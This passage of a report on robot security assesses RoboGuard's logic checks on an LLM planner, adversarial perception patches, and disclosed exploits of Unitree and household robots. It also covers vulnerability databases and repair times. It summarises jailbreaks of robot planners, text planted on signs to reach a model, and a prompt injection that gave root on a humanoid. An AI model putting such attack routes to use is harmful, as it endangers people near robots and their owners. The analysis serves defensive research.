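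3. Software joins the conditions into one formula, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and". It converts the formula into a simple machine with safe and unsafe states, and runs the planner's proposal through it step by step.
4. If the proposal ends in a safe state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies the safety conditions.

Ravichandran and colleagues say the replacement plan follows the original plan as far as safety allows. Their simplified algorithm, however, returns either the original plan or one built from the safety conditions alone.

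In simulated and real-world tests on a wheeled robot with a planner based on GPT-4o, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under jailbreaking attacks from 92.3% to below 2.5%, without making it worse at safe tasks. RoboGuard also reportedly withstood adaptive attacks. But at a rate of 2.5%, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 28 attempts if the attempts were independent.

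RoboGuard's output is proven to always satisfy the safety conditions, whatever the planner proposes. A language-model judge like PROTEA's cannot be given such a proof, but it may detect a danger that no designer thought of, while a logic check covers only the rules it has been given.

### Checking one rule: keep the blade away from hands

The following invented example uses the rule "never move a blade while a hand is within 50 cm". In temporal logic it becomes

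G ¬(blade_moving ∧ hand_near)

G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". The statement hand_near is true whenever the robot's perception system reports a hand less than 50 cm from the blade.

Suppose a person's hand is resting 80 cm from the knife holder and 30 cm from the cutting board. A trigger word has changed the last step of the plan, as in *MuTRAP*. The software works out where the blade and the hand will be at each step:

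| Step | Blade moving? | Closest distance to the hand | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the apple on the board | No | 80 cm | Kept |
| Grab the knife | Yes | 80 cm | Kept |
| Cut the hand | Yes | 0 cm | Broken |

For this rule, the checking machine needs only two states, "safe so far" and "broken". The plan's third step moves it to "broken", and no later step can move it back, so the software rejects the plan before the arm moves.

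The original plan to cut the apple would also have failed, because the board is only 30 cm from the hand. The rule doesn't depend on detecting an attack or knowing anyone's intent. A repaired plan could have the robot put down the apple, ask the person to move back, and pick up the knife only when the hand is far enough away.

RoboGuard's published examples use simpler conditions, such as which places the robot may enter. A distance rule is harder to enforce because people move. The hand might be 80 cm away during the check and 20 cm away when the blade arrives, so the system would also need a run-time monitor that keeps measuring the distance while the blade moves.

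### When the robot fails to see the hand

Suppose an adversarial patch on the person's sleeve makes the perception system report that no hand is present. Then hand_near is false at every step, so "blade moving and hand near" is never true, and every plan counts as obeying the rule.

A plan to "cut the hand" might still fail, because the robot's map no longer contains a hand. But the ordinary plan to cut the apple passes, and the blade comes down 30 cm from a hand that could move at any moment. An attacker who can hide the hand from the perception system doesn't need to tamper with the planner.

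RoboGuard's proof would remain valid throughout, because it shows that the plan satisfies the conditions given the map. It cannot show that the map is right. PROTEA has the same weakness, since it assumes an accurate description of the room and a trustworthy judge.

A plan check therefore helps more when an attack changes the system's decision than when it changes what the system identifies. In the small-vehicle test, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle but still chose to drive on, and a separate rule against driving into obstacles would probably have stopped it. In the police-car test, the sign caused the system to identify the wrong car, so a rule requiring it to follow the right car would have relied on that misidentification.

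Planted text might reach the protected model that writes RoboGuard's conditions. That model never receives the user's messages, but it does receive the map. If the mapping software copied the words on a sign into an object's description, an attacker could get text to the model by putting up a sign. The published success rates are for jailbreaks of the planner, so they provide little evidence about this kind of attack.

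A designer can make false perception less dangerous by requiring positive evidence of safety:

G (blade_moving → area_clear)

The arrow means that the blade may move only if the area is clear. When every sensor works perfectly, this rule has the same effect as the earlier one. When a camera is covered or its picture is unclear, the earlier rule lets the blade move because no sensor has detected a hand, while this rule stops it because no sensor has confirmed that the area is empty.

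The second version still fails if the camera's model wrongly classifies the table as empty with high confidence. The confirmation should therefore come from a sensor that works differently, such as a light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beams. A light curtain cannot distinguish a hand from a sleeve and would sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, but a printed pattern will not prevent it from detecting an arm.

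## Ordinary software flaws in humanoid and household robots

RoboGuard and PROTEA check a robot's plan before the robot carries it out, but neither helps once an attacker controls the computer that runs the check. Attackers can often gain that control without attacking a trained model. Since 2025, researchers have taken control of a humanoid robot, a robotic lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a robot vacuum cleaner. They used passwords shared by every unit, Bluetooth connections open to strangers, and cloud services that did not check who owned which robot. Engineers knew how to prevent nearly all of these flaws long before these robots were built.

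### How outsiders got into the Unitree G1

The Chinese company Unitree makes robot dogs and humanoids. Research labs and universities increasingly use its G1 humanoid, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). In April 2025, after reports of a backdoor in one of its products, Unitree said that newer models, including its humanoids, had more secure software and were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). "Backdoor" here means concealed access to a machine, not behaviour hidden in a model. Unitree's statement covered only that flaw, and the humanoids had others.

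On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack called UniPwn. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes how it gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of two robot dogs and two humanoids, including the G1. The attack exploited the interface owners use to give a new robot its Wi-Fi details. Every robot contained the same secret keys, and the software did not keep the Wi-Fi details separate from commands, a flaw similar to SQL injection. There was no official patch, and BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and call the maker.

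In the same month, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the Spanish security company Alias Robotics published *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an audit of the G1. He found that the robot had several layers of protection but was still open to attack, and that it sent data to outside servers without telling the user or asking for consent. Two of these connections together carried about 1.4 megabits of sensor data a second, or roughly 640 megabytes an hour. Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI agent on the robot that mapped Unitree's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them, which shows that a hijacked robot can threaten the networks it connects to as well as the people near it.

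Olivier Laflamme's UniBLEed report followed on 27 August 2026. It covers the G1 EDU, a version Unitree lists as a separate model, and describes two ways to gain root access, meaning complete control of a computer. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. The computer he took over controls the robot's camera, speaker and motors.

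One attack started over Bluetooth. The robot would begin an exchange with any nearby device without pairing, the step in which two devices establish that they may talk to each other. It then sent its secret key in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned that robot. With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join his Wi-Fi network and then use a memory error in its Bluetooth software to gain root access.

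This improved on 2025 in one respect, since each key now seems to have belonged to one robot rather than a whole product line. The maker had fixed one flaw in the attack chain but left the next one exploitable.

The other attack went through the robot's chat module, which accepts uploaded documents as background knowledge. The module did not properly check where it stored them, so someone on the same network could place a program where another service would run it with full privileges. The attack did not involve the language model behind the chat. Adding a chatbot to a robot also adds ordinary code for saving files and passing messages, which attackers can exploit.

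Another team, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, did attack the model and presented their work in late 2025 at the annual congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association. According to the abstract, which appears in Thinkst's *Skynet Starter Kit*, they used prompt injection against the robot's AI agent to gain root access. They also report a flaw in Unitree's cloud that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Such an attack is potentially much worse than UniBLEed because the attacker doesn't have to be within Bluetooth range.

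In a test with two robots in one room, Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range without further help. Such an attack might spread through a warehouse with dozens of G1s. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree's cloud fix has since broken the exact sequence he used.

Laflamme says an intruder could spy through the cameras, replace the robot's AI models and disable collision detection. These follow fairly directly from root access, but the physical consequences remain untested, and he did not report making a G1 collide with a person.

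### From report to repair

Unitree's handling of reports seems to have improved a good deal between the two Bluetooth attacks. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) is the best record of the change and covers two flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found the first flaw two days after their robot arrived, and Unitree replied the day after they contacted it.

| Date | Event |
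|---|---|
| 20 September 2025 | Makris and Finisterre publish UniPwn, with no official patch available |
| 30 October 2025 | Laflamme and Peng send Unitree details of the first Go2 flaw |
| 3 November 2025 | They submit evidence of the second Go2 flaw |
| 19 November 2025 | Unitree opens a formal disclosure programme |
| 24 February 2026 | Unitree distributes an update for the second Go2 flaw |
| May 2026 | Laflamme discovers the missing ownership check for the G1 EDU |
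| July 2026 | Unitree adds the check to its cloud service |
| 6 August 2026 | Unitree pays Laflamme a bounty of $5,000 |
| 27 August 2026 | Laflamme publishes UniBLEed |
| 1 September 2026 | Unitree reportedly releases firmware that blocks the Bluetooth attack |

Unitree took 16 weeks from the submission of evidence to release the Go2 update. The G1 cloud fix took about two months, and owners did not have to install anything. Before the Go2 fix was ready, somebody passed the confidential report to people outside Unitree, and a researcher at a Chinese security lab unknowingly shared it on social media. The researcher deleted the post when Laflamme and Peng complained. Coordinated disclosure depends on the maker keeping a report secret until the fix is ready, and that failed here even though Unitree was cooperative. Laflamme still praises Unitree's security team, which he calls "stretched extremely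 thin".

Accounts of the G1 bounty differ. Laflamme's timeline, as Paganini quotes it, gives $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chat module. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives a total of $6,700. A later payment from Unitree might explain the difference, but neither account mentions one.

The G1 flaws are probably fixed for owners who have installed firmware version 1.5.5.0, but no outsider seems to have confirmed this. The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version on 28 August. Хакер reported on 2 September that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but did not link them to a public release. According to the later account in Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says that version 1.5.5.0 came out on 1 September and reportedly blocks the attack, although he has not checked it himself.

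The July cloud fix stops the service from giving a robot's key to strangers, but anyone who had already obtained a key could still use it on a robot with the old firmware.

### Three household products and 38 flaws

Unitree attracts more attention than most makers because its robots are famous and comparatively cheap. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report 38 flaws in three robots that few security researchers would think of buying. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which sells a protection system for robots and developed the AI tool used in the tests. Laflamme and Peng are co-authors, so this study and the Unitree findings are not fully independent.

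| Product | Flaws | What the tests confirmed | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a password, and a login shared by the whole fleet | Moving another owner's mower |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Open Bluetooth access, and retrieval of other owners' data | Injuring a wearer through the motors |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | 16 commands without authentication, including motor control | Making the robot fall off a window |

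The mower had a maintenance connection that gave full access to anyone on the same network. Every unit also contained the same login details for the maker's message server, which still had its default administrator password. Through the server, the researchers could list 267 connected mowers and send messages on the channels that carry their commands. The test mower sent its position to the server every 30 seconds without encryption and stored a detailed three-dimensional map of the property. Someone else may have found the server first, because one outside computer had stayed connected to it for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not identify the computer's owner, who could have been a criminal, a curious customer or a Hookii contractor.

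The exoskeleton straps onto the wearer and drives the legs with two motors, so a false command could conceivably throw someone off balance on a mountain path. It accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone in range. The researchers examined the phone app and counted 177 commands, some of which control the motors. They also found code that might reverse a motor setting, but did not confirm this with a working attack, so the physical danger is plausible but unproven. The privacy risk is better established, because the team retrieved owners' email addresses and usage histories and found a password for a support mailbox holding an estimated 3,300 messages.

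The window cleaner clings to the glass by suction. It accepted commands without authentication and new firmware data without checking who had made it. An attacker within range, perhaps 70 metres according to the radio module's data sheet, could in principle switch off the suction while the robot is high on a building. The researchers used harmless test data and did not try this.

They rated the severity of the flaws themselves and put 30 of the 38 in the top two categories, critical and high, including the two exoskeleton flaws they had only inferred from code. They decided not to request entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, because they think it does little to get flaws repaired. That makes the claims harder for outsiders to check, and owners who look up a product in CVE will not find these flaws. The two G1 flaws do have CVE entries. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026),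 a record from the Spanish cybersecurity agency, gives the chat-module flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives 7.7 for the Bluetooth flaw, which is more complicated to exploit.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports" or outside security research. The paper quotes no reply from Hookii or HOBOT. The paper presents Hypershell's refusal as part of a wider pattern in which East Asian manufacturers often ignore or reject reports from abroad. One refusal is weak support for this, and Unitree is a counterexample, since it answered Laflamme within a day and later paid him.

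### What the AI tool contributed

The study's main claim is that AI now lets almost anyone find such flaws. The researchers used CAI, a language-model agent that runs security tests. They gave it only the name of each product, and it looked for connections, proposed weaknesses and helped write working attacks. It took about seven hours for all three robots, while the researchers estimate that human experts would have taken 33.

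That saving is useful, but it is much smaller than the one claimed in the abstract, where the researchers write that finding the flaws would previously have taken months. The 33 hours are also an estimate, and the researchers say their times are not controlled measurements. For the exoskeleton, a separate team of people actually did the testing and obtained similar results in about five hours, so that product doesn't reveal much about the limits of an AI tool.

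Human operators guided the tool's tests and stepped in when these reached the makers' cloud systems, although the abstract describes the discovery as automated. The operators were security professionals, so the experiment can't show what a beginner would achieve. A proper test would give the same robots to novices with and without the tool and count the confirmed flaws in each group.

The direction of the claim still seems right. Checking a mower for an open connection or a default password is repetitive work that an AI agent can do cheaply, and many small makers have probably relied on nobody checking. Makers can also run such agents themselves before selling a product, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend.

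Their other recommendation, that robots carry defensive AI agents to detect intrusions and repair flaws while running, is less convincing. Their company would be well placed to sell these agents, and the password that the mower needed on its maintenance connection can be added without one.

### Robots seen and robots controlled

The alarming numbers reported for flaws in a maker's cloud service often count the machines a researcher could see. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes such a flaw in Shark vacuum cleaners. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate for connecting to the cloud, but the certificate's permissions were far too broad. Someone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region.

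The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, tested this on two vacuums he had bought and gained control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, this gave access to the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He then watched one cloud region for 24 hours and saw serial numbers for more than 1.5 million devices. About 674,000 of them sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature.

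| Robot | Seen through the cloud | Control that the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Shark vacuum | More than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 with the relevant reply | The researcher's own second vacuum |
| Hookii mower | 267 connected mowers | Full control of the test mower, and the ability to send commands to the rest |
| Unitree G1 EDU | No count | Four robots, two of them in the test of spreading |

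Nobody has shown that a stranger could have controlled all 674,000 vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. The figure still roughly indicates how many homes could have been exposed. Researchers who are careful about the law test only their own devices, so they will always control fewer devices than an attacker might.

SharkNinja, the maker, says it "completely addressed" the problem, and tokay0 records it as fixed on 20 July 2026. The company made the fix in the cloud, which protected every vacuum at once. A flaw in a window-cleaning robot's firmware exposes only machines within radio range, but it may remain for the life of the product.

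### Basic controls and what each would have stopped

| Control | Cases it would have stopped or limited |
|---|---|
| A different secret key in every device | The 2025 attack on Unitree robots, Hookii |
| Authentication before any command | Hookii, Hypershell, HOBOT |
| Ownership and permission checks | The 2026 Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU, Shark, Hypershell |
| Signed updates | Hypershell, HOBOT, Unitree |
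| Separation of chat software from motor control | The chat-module attack on the G1 EDU |

Separate keys are not enough, as the Shark and G1 EDU cases show. A certificate can prove which vacuum is connecting (authentication), but the server must still check whether that vacuum may command another one (authorisation). A product can get one of these right and the other completely wrong.

Authentication on the device is the simplest control here. The window cleaner could require someone to press a button on its case before accepting a new phone. More expensive machines also lack on-device authentication. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports an INCIBE advisory on the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in. An intruder could watch through its cameras and steer it, and the advisory listed no fix.

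Updates need a digital signature, which the maker creates with a private key and the robot verifies with a public one. The exoskeleton instead used a 16-bit checksum. A checksum catches accidental damage to a file, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. Encryption doesn't solve the problem if the robot contains the key, because an attacker may use it to encrypt altered firmware that the robot will accept. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this kind of weakness in Unitree's updates, which relied on key material that attackers could obtain.

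Some makers already use these controls. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) describes a robot dog that verifies the signature on an update before installing it and refuses to run altered software. The company's *Stretch Security* (2025) describes a warehouse robot with secure boot, encrypted storage and encrypted connections. These are the maker's own descriptions, not independent tests, but they show that the methods were available for commercial robots before the G1 findings.

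None of the controls would have removed the memory error in the G1's Bluetooth software. Finding such errors takes careful programming and testing. But an ownership check would have kept most strangers from reaching the faulty code, and several modest controls like this can together provide decent protection.

Separating the chat module from the motors would limit the damage from a break-in. The module could run without root privileges on its own computer and send only requests from a short list, such as "wave" or "walk to the door". A separate controller would enforce speed and force limits that the main computer could not change. An intruder who took over the chat module could still make the robot wave, but could not disable its collision detection.

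Researchers are less likely to accept this separation, because they buy a robot to reprogram how it moves. Laflamme reports that one of the Go2 flaws will probably remain unfixed in the EDU version because of what its buyers need. A maker could still ship such robots with the motors locked and let the owner unlock them with a physical switch, so that they are unlocked only if someone has chosen it.

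## Measuring the gap between deployment and security

A default password on a lawnmower server is evidence about only one maker, while the claim that deployment has outrun security covers whole industries over several years. Testing that claim requires tracking both the number of machines in use and how well their makers secure them, for the same machines and years. Security could perhaps be measured by the share of machines with a known flaw that nobody has fixed.

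Even with both series, people could disagree about what "outrun" means. Suppose 10,000 delivery robots were in use in 2022 and 40% of them, or 4,000, had a known, unrepaired flaw. By 2026 there are 50,000 robots, and the share with such a flaw has fallen to 10%, or 5,000 robots. Anyone judging the makers would say that security is catching up because the share has fallen, but anyone adding up the possible harm would say that it is falling behind because attackers have 1,000 more targets.

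### Counting the machines

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, and put the number in use at about 4.66 million. Alphabet reported in April 2025 that Waymo, its robotaxi company, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, five times as many as a year before. Google lists the countries where Gemini for Home is available but not how many households use it.

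Deployment figures count different things. The number of rides can increase because the same cars work longer hours. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and contain no trained model. Makers of humanoid robots often announce orders or shipments, which include robots sent to laboratories. Nobody seems to publish the number of AI components in use. For security, that number matters more than annual sales, because old machines stay vulnerable long after their makers have moved on to newer models.

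Still, few people would dispute that deployment is growing quickly. Security practice is much harder to measure.

### The December 2026 database

The most ambitious attempt to measure this gap so far is an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026 with help from the security company VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

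| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 assessed | 0.7% |
| Robot flaw that needs no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |
| Robot flaw with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |

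Most records in the first row don't concern robots. Only 255 records are specific to robots, so even if the community assessed all of them, they would make up less than a quarter of the 1,134. The rest concern drones and AI software, and unsurprisingly, an attacker can reach such software over a network. The 229 assessed records missing from the first two rows presumably describe attacks that need an account or a program already on the machine.

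Even the robot figures are counts of flaws, so they don't measure how many machines an attacker could reach. A password shared by a whole fleet and a fault in a prototype that sold forty units may each get one record. The database also suits ordinary software flaws better than attacks on trained models. An attack that uses an altered road sign, for example, exploits no particular line of code, so it is unlikely to get a record.

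### Why "no confirmed fix" does not mean unfixed

Of the AI software records, 90% had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 49.8% of the robot records. This is the closest the analysis comes to measuring security practice, but it is easy to misread because the 128 robot records without such evidence can include several quite different situations.

Some flaws are still open, such as those in the Vision 60 robot dog, for which INCIBE's advisory listed no fix. Others, such as those in the G1 EDU's firmware, have reportedly had some repair by the maker that outsiders haven't checked. A maker may also repair a cloud service without announcing it, leaving no new version number to record.

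Official records can also be wrong. In September 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised owners of two Eufy robot vacuums to update to version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October it corrected this to 1.4.6 or later for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 or later for the Omni X10 Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026). An X10 Pro running version 1.6.4 or later, but earlier than 3.1.36, would have met the September advice and might still have had the flaw.

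The true share of repaired robot flaws is therefore between 49.8% and 100%, assuming the confirmed fixes are real. To match the 90% for AI software, makers would have to have repaired about 230 of the 255 flaws, including 103 (80%) of the 128 unconfirmed ones. That many silent repairs seems unlikely, so some of the gap is probably real. But part of the 40-point difference must come from how easily outsiders can see a repair, since much AI software is open source and anyone can look up the change that fixed a flaw, while robot firmware is usually closed.

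A confirmed fix also doesn't mean anyone has installed it. In 2026 Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people, released a patch for a flaw that let anyone who could reach a certain network service take over the arm's controller. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that the patch does nothing until the owner installs it. A database would list the flaw as fixed on the day of the release, but a factory that avoids stopping its production line might run the old version for years.

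### Who looks for flaws, and who counts them

A flaw enters a vulnerability database only if somebody buys or borrows the robot, tests it and publishes the result. Cheap or well-known robots get more of this scrutiny than, for example, a hospital delivery robot that is available only by lease. A product with no recorded flaws may be secure, or it may not have been tested.

Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, argued that general databases' coverage of robots was sparse and biased, and offered a specialised database run by their company, Alias Robotics. In a forum thread also called *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a developer, Joe, replied that the US national database lacked robot flaws only because people had not submitted any, and that his own group had submitted three that year.

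The Alias database already held more than 280 flaws when the company announced it in that thread, compared with 255 robot-specific records in the new database seven years later. Alias also counted weaknesses that might never lead to a working attack, so the lower figure isn't evidence that robots have improved. The totals depend at least as much on the rules for inclusion as on the robots. A single project can also shift them. The 38 flaws found in a mower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner equal 15% of the new database's robot-specific records, although the researchers requested no CVE entries for them and the database may leave them out.

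VicOne sells security products to makers and operators of robots, and advertises that it has uncovered more than 180 previously unknown flaws. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but according to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory, LAB R7, organise the community's hacking village. VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* invites outsiders to report robot flaws to the laboratory and refers to the company's scope as a CNA, an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. VicOne can therefore find a flaw, give it a number, help build the database in which it is counted and sell protection against it.

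A commercial interest doesn't make the records false, since they describe public disclosures that others can check. Few people without such an interest would pay for this work. The interest matters most where the records depend on judgement, as with the 81 flaws that could seriously affect physical safety. The community stresses that this number comes from its own analysis and is not a count of proven attacks.

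In marketing before DEF CON in August 2026, VicOne said it had tracked more than 20 public "security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" involving AI-driven machines over 18 months. This total combines incidents, which could be crimes, with disclosures, which are usually researchers' reports on robots they own, so it doesn't measure the number of attacks or the number of flaws.

### Robot tests in 2017 and 2026

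*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security company IOActive, comes closer to a comparison over time. One IOActive researcher worked on a set of robot tests in 2017 and contributed to Alias Robotics' 2026 study of household robots.

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots tested | More than a dozen, from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots | Three consumer products |
| Flaws found | Nearly 50 | 38 |
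| Flaws per robot | About 4 at most | About 13 |
| Makers' responses | Four of six replied | One reported reply, which declined to take reports |

The number of flaws found per robot roughly tripled between the 2017 and 2026 samples, but this doesn't show that security declined. The 2017 sample included humanoids and industrial arms, which the 2026 sample did not. The 2026 team also had an AI tool that made searching for flaws easier, and the 2017 team would presumably have found more if it had spent longer on each robot.

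The comparison does support the claim that the same kinds of flaw persist. In both years, the testers found unauthenticated network services, unencrypted communication and unsigned updates. Such products were still on the market after nine years of published advice. A few examples are enough to support this conclusion, so the small sample matters much less.

IOActive also concludes that the industry's relationship with researchers "has not materially improved". In 2017, two makers promised fixes they never delivered, and one flaw took more than a year to fix. Both samples include so few makers that one better response could change this conclusion. Universal Robots, whose products were in the 2017 tests, had a familiar type of flaw in 2026: a network service that accepted commands without a login. But Vera Mens of the security company Claroty reported it through two official coordination bodies,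 and the maker had a patch ready and told every customer to install it. Unitree now pays for reports of flaws. Some makers seem to have become better at handling flaws, though not much better at avoiding them.

### Measuring repair times

The time from report to repair would be a better measure of security practice than a count of flaws, because it depends less on how hard people search for them. Google took 89 days to stop the notification attack on Gemini, Unitree took 16 weeks to fix its robot dog, and IOActive waited a year or more for one repair after 2017. These are only a few flaws with public timelines, so they don't establish a typical repair time.

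Average repair times can also mislead, because they leave out flaws that nobody has repaired. If a maker fixes three of ten reported flaws, after 60, 90 and 120 days, and leaves the other seven open for at least two years, the average repair time is still only 90 days. The share of all reported flaws repaired within a fixed period, here 30% within 120 days, would be more informative.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis supported by Alias Robotics, blames slow progress on incentives. He argues that makers are not held accountable for security and that the burden falls on users. The argument fits Hypershell's refusal to accept any reports, but it fits less well for makers with reputations to protect, such as Unitree and Google.

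### What engineers and researchers say

Another approach is to survey the people who build these machines. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis draws on surveys of users of ROS (a widely used collection of robot software), its industrial version, and PX4 (an autopilot for drones), as well as people at the 2020 European Robotics Forum. These groups are a sensible choice because they include many of the engineers whose habits end up in products. But survey answers are opinions about security, and people who care about the subject are more likely to respond. The forum survey also predates robots that use large language models to plan their tasks.

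The better-known evidence on trained models comes from outside robotics. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and concluded that they lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. Twenty-eight interviews can reveal a common problem but can't establish how common it is among makers of cars or robots, and the findings are now six years old and may be out of date.

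A review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, approaches the problem from the research side. In *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues look at large AI models in energy, water, transport and similar services. They describe a mismatch between what researchers commonly assume and what operators face:

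| Common assumption in research | Situation of an operator |
|---|---|
| Tests take place offline | The system has to keep running |
| The tester can examine the model | A supplier keeps the model closed |
| The test environment is controlled | New software runs alongside old equipment |
| The attacker's abilities have known limits | An attacker may combine several routes |
| Time is rarely a constraint | Somebody must intervene before a physical process becomes dangerous |

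The last two entries in the right-hand column paraphrase the review's wider argument. The overall mismatch is easy to see in cars and robots. For example, a car maker that buys a perception model may be unable to inspect it, and nobody can take every car off the road to run a test.

Thapa and colleagues propose judging a deployment by five criteria: how quickly the operator can contain an attack after detecting it, whether people can understand the model's output, how well the model resists manipulation, how the operator manages suppliers, and how the operator responds to incidents. Containment time is the most useful for comparing products, because a tester could measure it in seconds on a robot or in weeks across a fleet.

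The review also states that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than assurance is maturing, which is nearly the claim this section examines. The introduction gives this, with references, as a reason the review is timely. The review itself is a qualitative synthesis: the team wrote 50 questions, ten for each of five kinds of risk, and sorted the literature by them. This method can organise what people already believe about the gap, but it can't measure how fast adoption or assurance is advancing, so I would classify the statement as informed opinion.

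### Attacks that have happened

In autumn 2026, attackers caused physical damage through networked control equipment. Starting in October, they raised the temperature in refrigeration plants in several European countries. Temperatures inside some of the plants reportedly reached 50 °C, operators threw away large amounts of food, and fires broke out at some sites, according to Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ* (2026).

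Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, linked the tampering to a Danfoss controller that shops use for their refrigerators and that maintenance companies can operate remotely. The Dutch security company Midnight Blue then examined the controller and found six serious flaws in one hour, by hand, without AI. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used these flaws. When Mynavi News reported on the flaws in November, Danfoss had no patch. The BSI had announced that the latest firmware was unaffected, but corrected itself the same day.

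Mynavi News mentions no AI component in the controllers, and the attackers apparently only needed to change a temperature setting. Authorities in Belgium, Ireland and Germany advised owners to take the management interface off the internet, which would be equally good advice for robot owners.

Larger collections of attack data show the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company that filters its customers' internet traffic, blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras accounted for more than 93% of the attacks aimed at a specific type of device. Of the different malware files Zscaler saw, 92.9% belonged to Mirai, a ten-year-old family that takes over devices and uses them to flood websites with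 traffic. Some attackers still tried to exploit a 13-year-old router flaw.

These figures count blocked attempts against one company's customers, so they don't measure successful attacks or represent ordinary homes. One persistent campaign against a single chemical manufacturer helped make Germany the most attacked country. The attacks are still relevant to AI devices, because someone who wants a device to send junk traffic has no reason to care whether it contains a trained model and will take over a robot vacuum the same way as a camera.

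There seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal or hostile state manipulating the trained model in a car, robot or home device in everyday use. Researchers carried out the Gemini, traffic-sign sticker and trigger-word attacks on their own equipment or with permission. The field's terms can mislead readers about this. IEEE RAS relayed a description of UniPwn as the first major public exploit of its kind, but "public exploit" means that researchers published a working method, not that anyone used it against a victim.

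The nearest thing to an exception is a 2023 protest in San Francisco, in which activists stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The activists deliberately exploited how the cars responded to sensor input, and the method worked on cars in service. But it required no knowledge of machine learning, and it made the cars stop, which is what a cautious designer would want them to do.

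The absence of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. An owner whose robot drops a cup will assume it malfunctioned, and a crash investigator may find no trace of a sticker that someone has since removed. Attackers also have easier options for now, such as open Bluetooth connections and default passwords. If makers fix these, the trained model may become the easiest remaining target, and the absence of attacks in 2026 is weak evidence of how often models would be attacked then.

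### What the evidence can support

| Evidence | What it measures | What it lacks for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| The December 2026 database | Published flaws, and part of the repair rate | Earlier years and the number of machines in use |
| IOActive's two sets of tests | Flaws in selected products | The same products and methods both times |
| Surveys and interviews | Opinion | Repeated questions to a representative group |
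| The CSIRO review | Informed opinion | Measurements |
| Zscaler's traffic data | Attempted attacks | Successful attacks, and any link to AI components |
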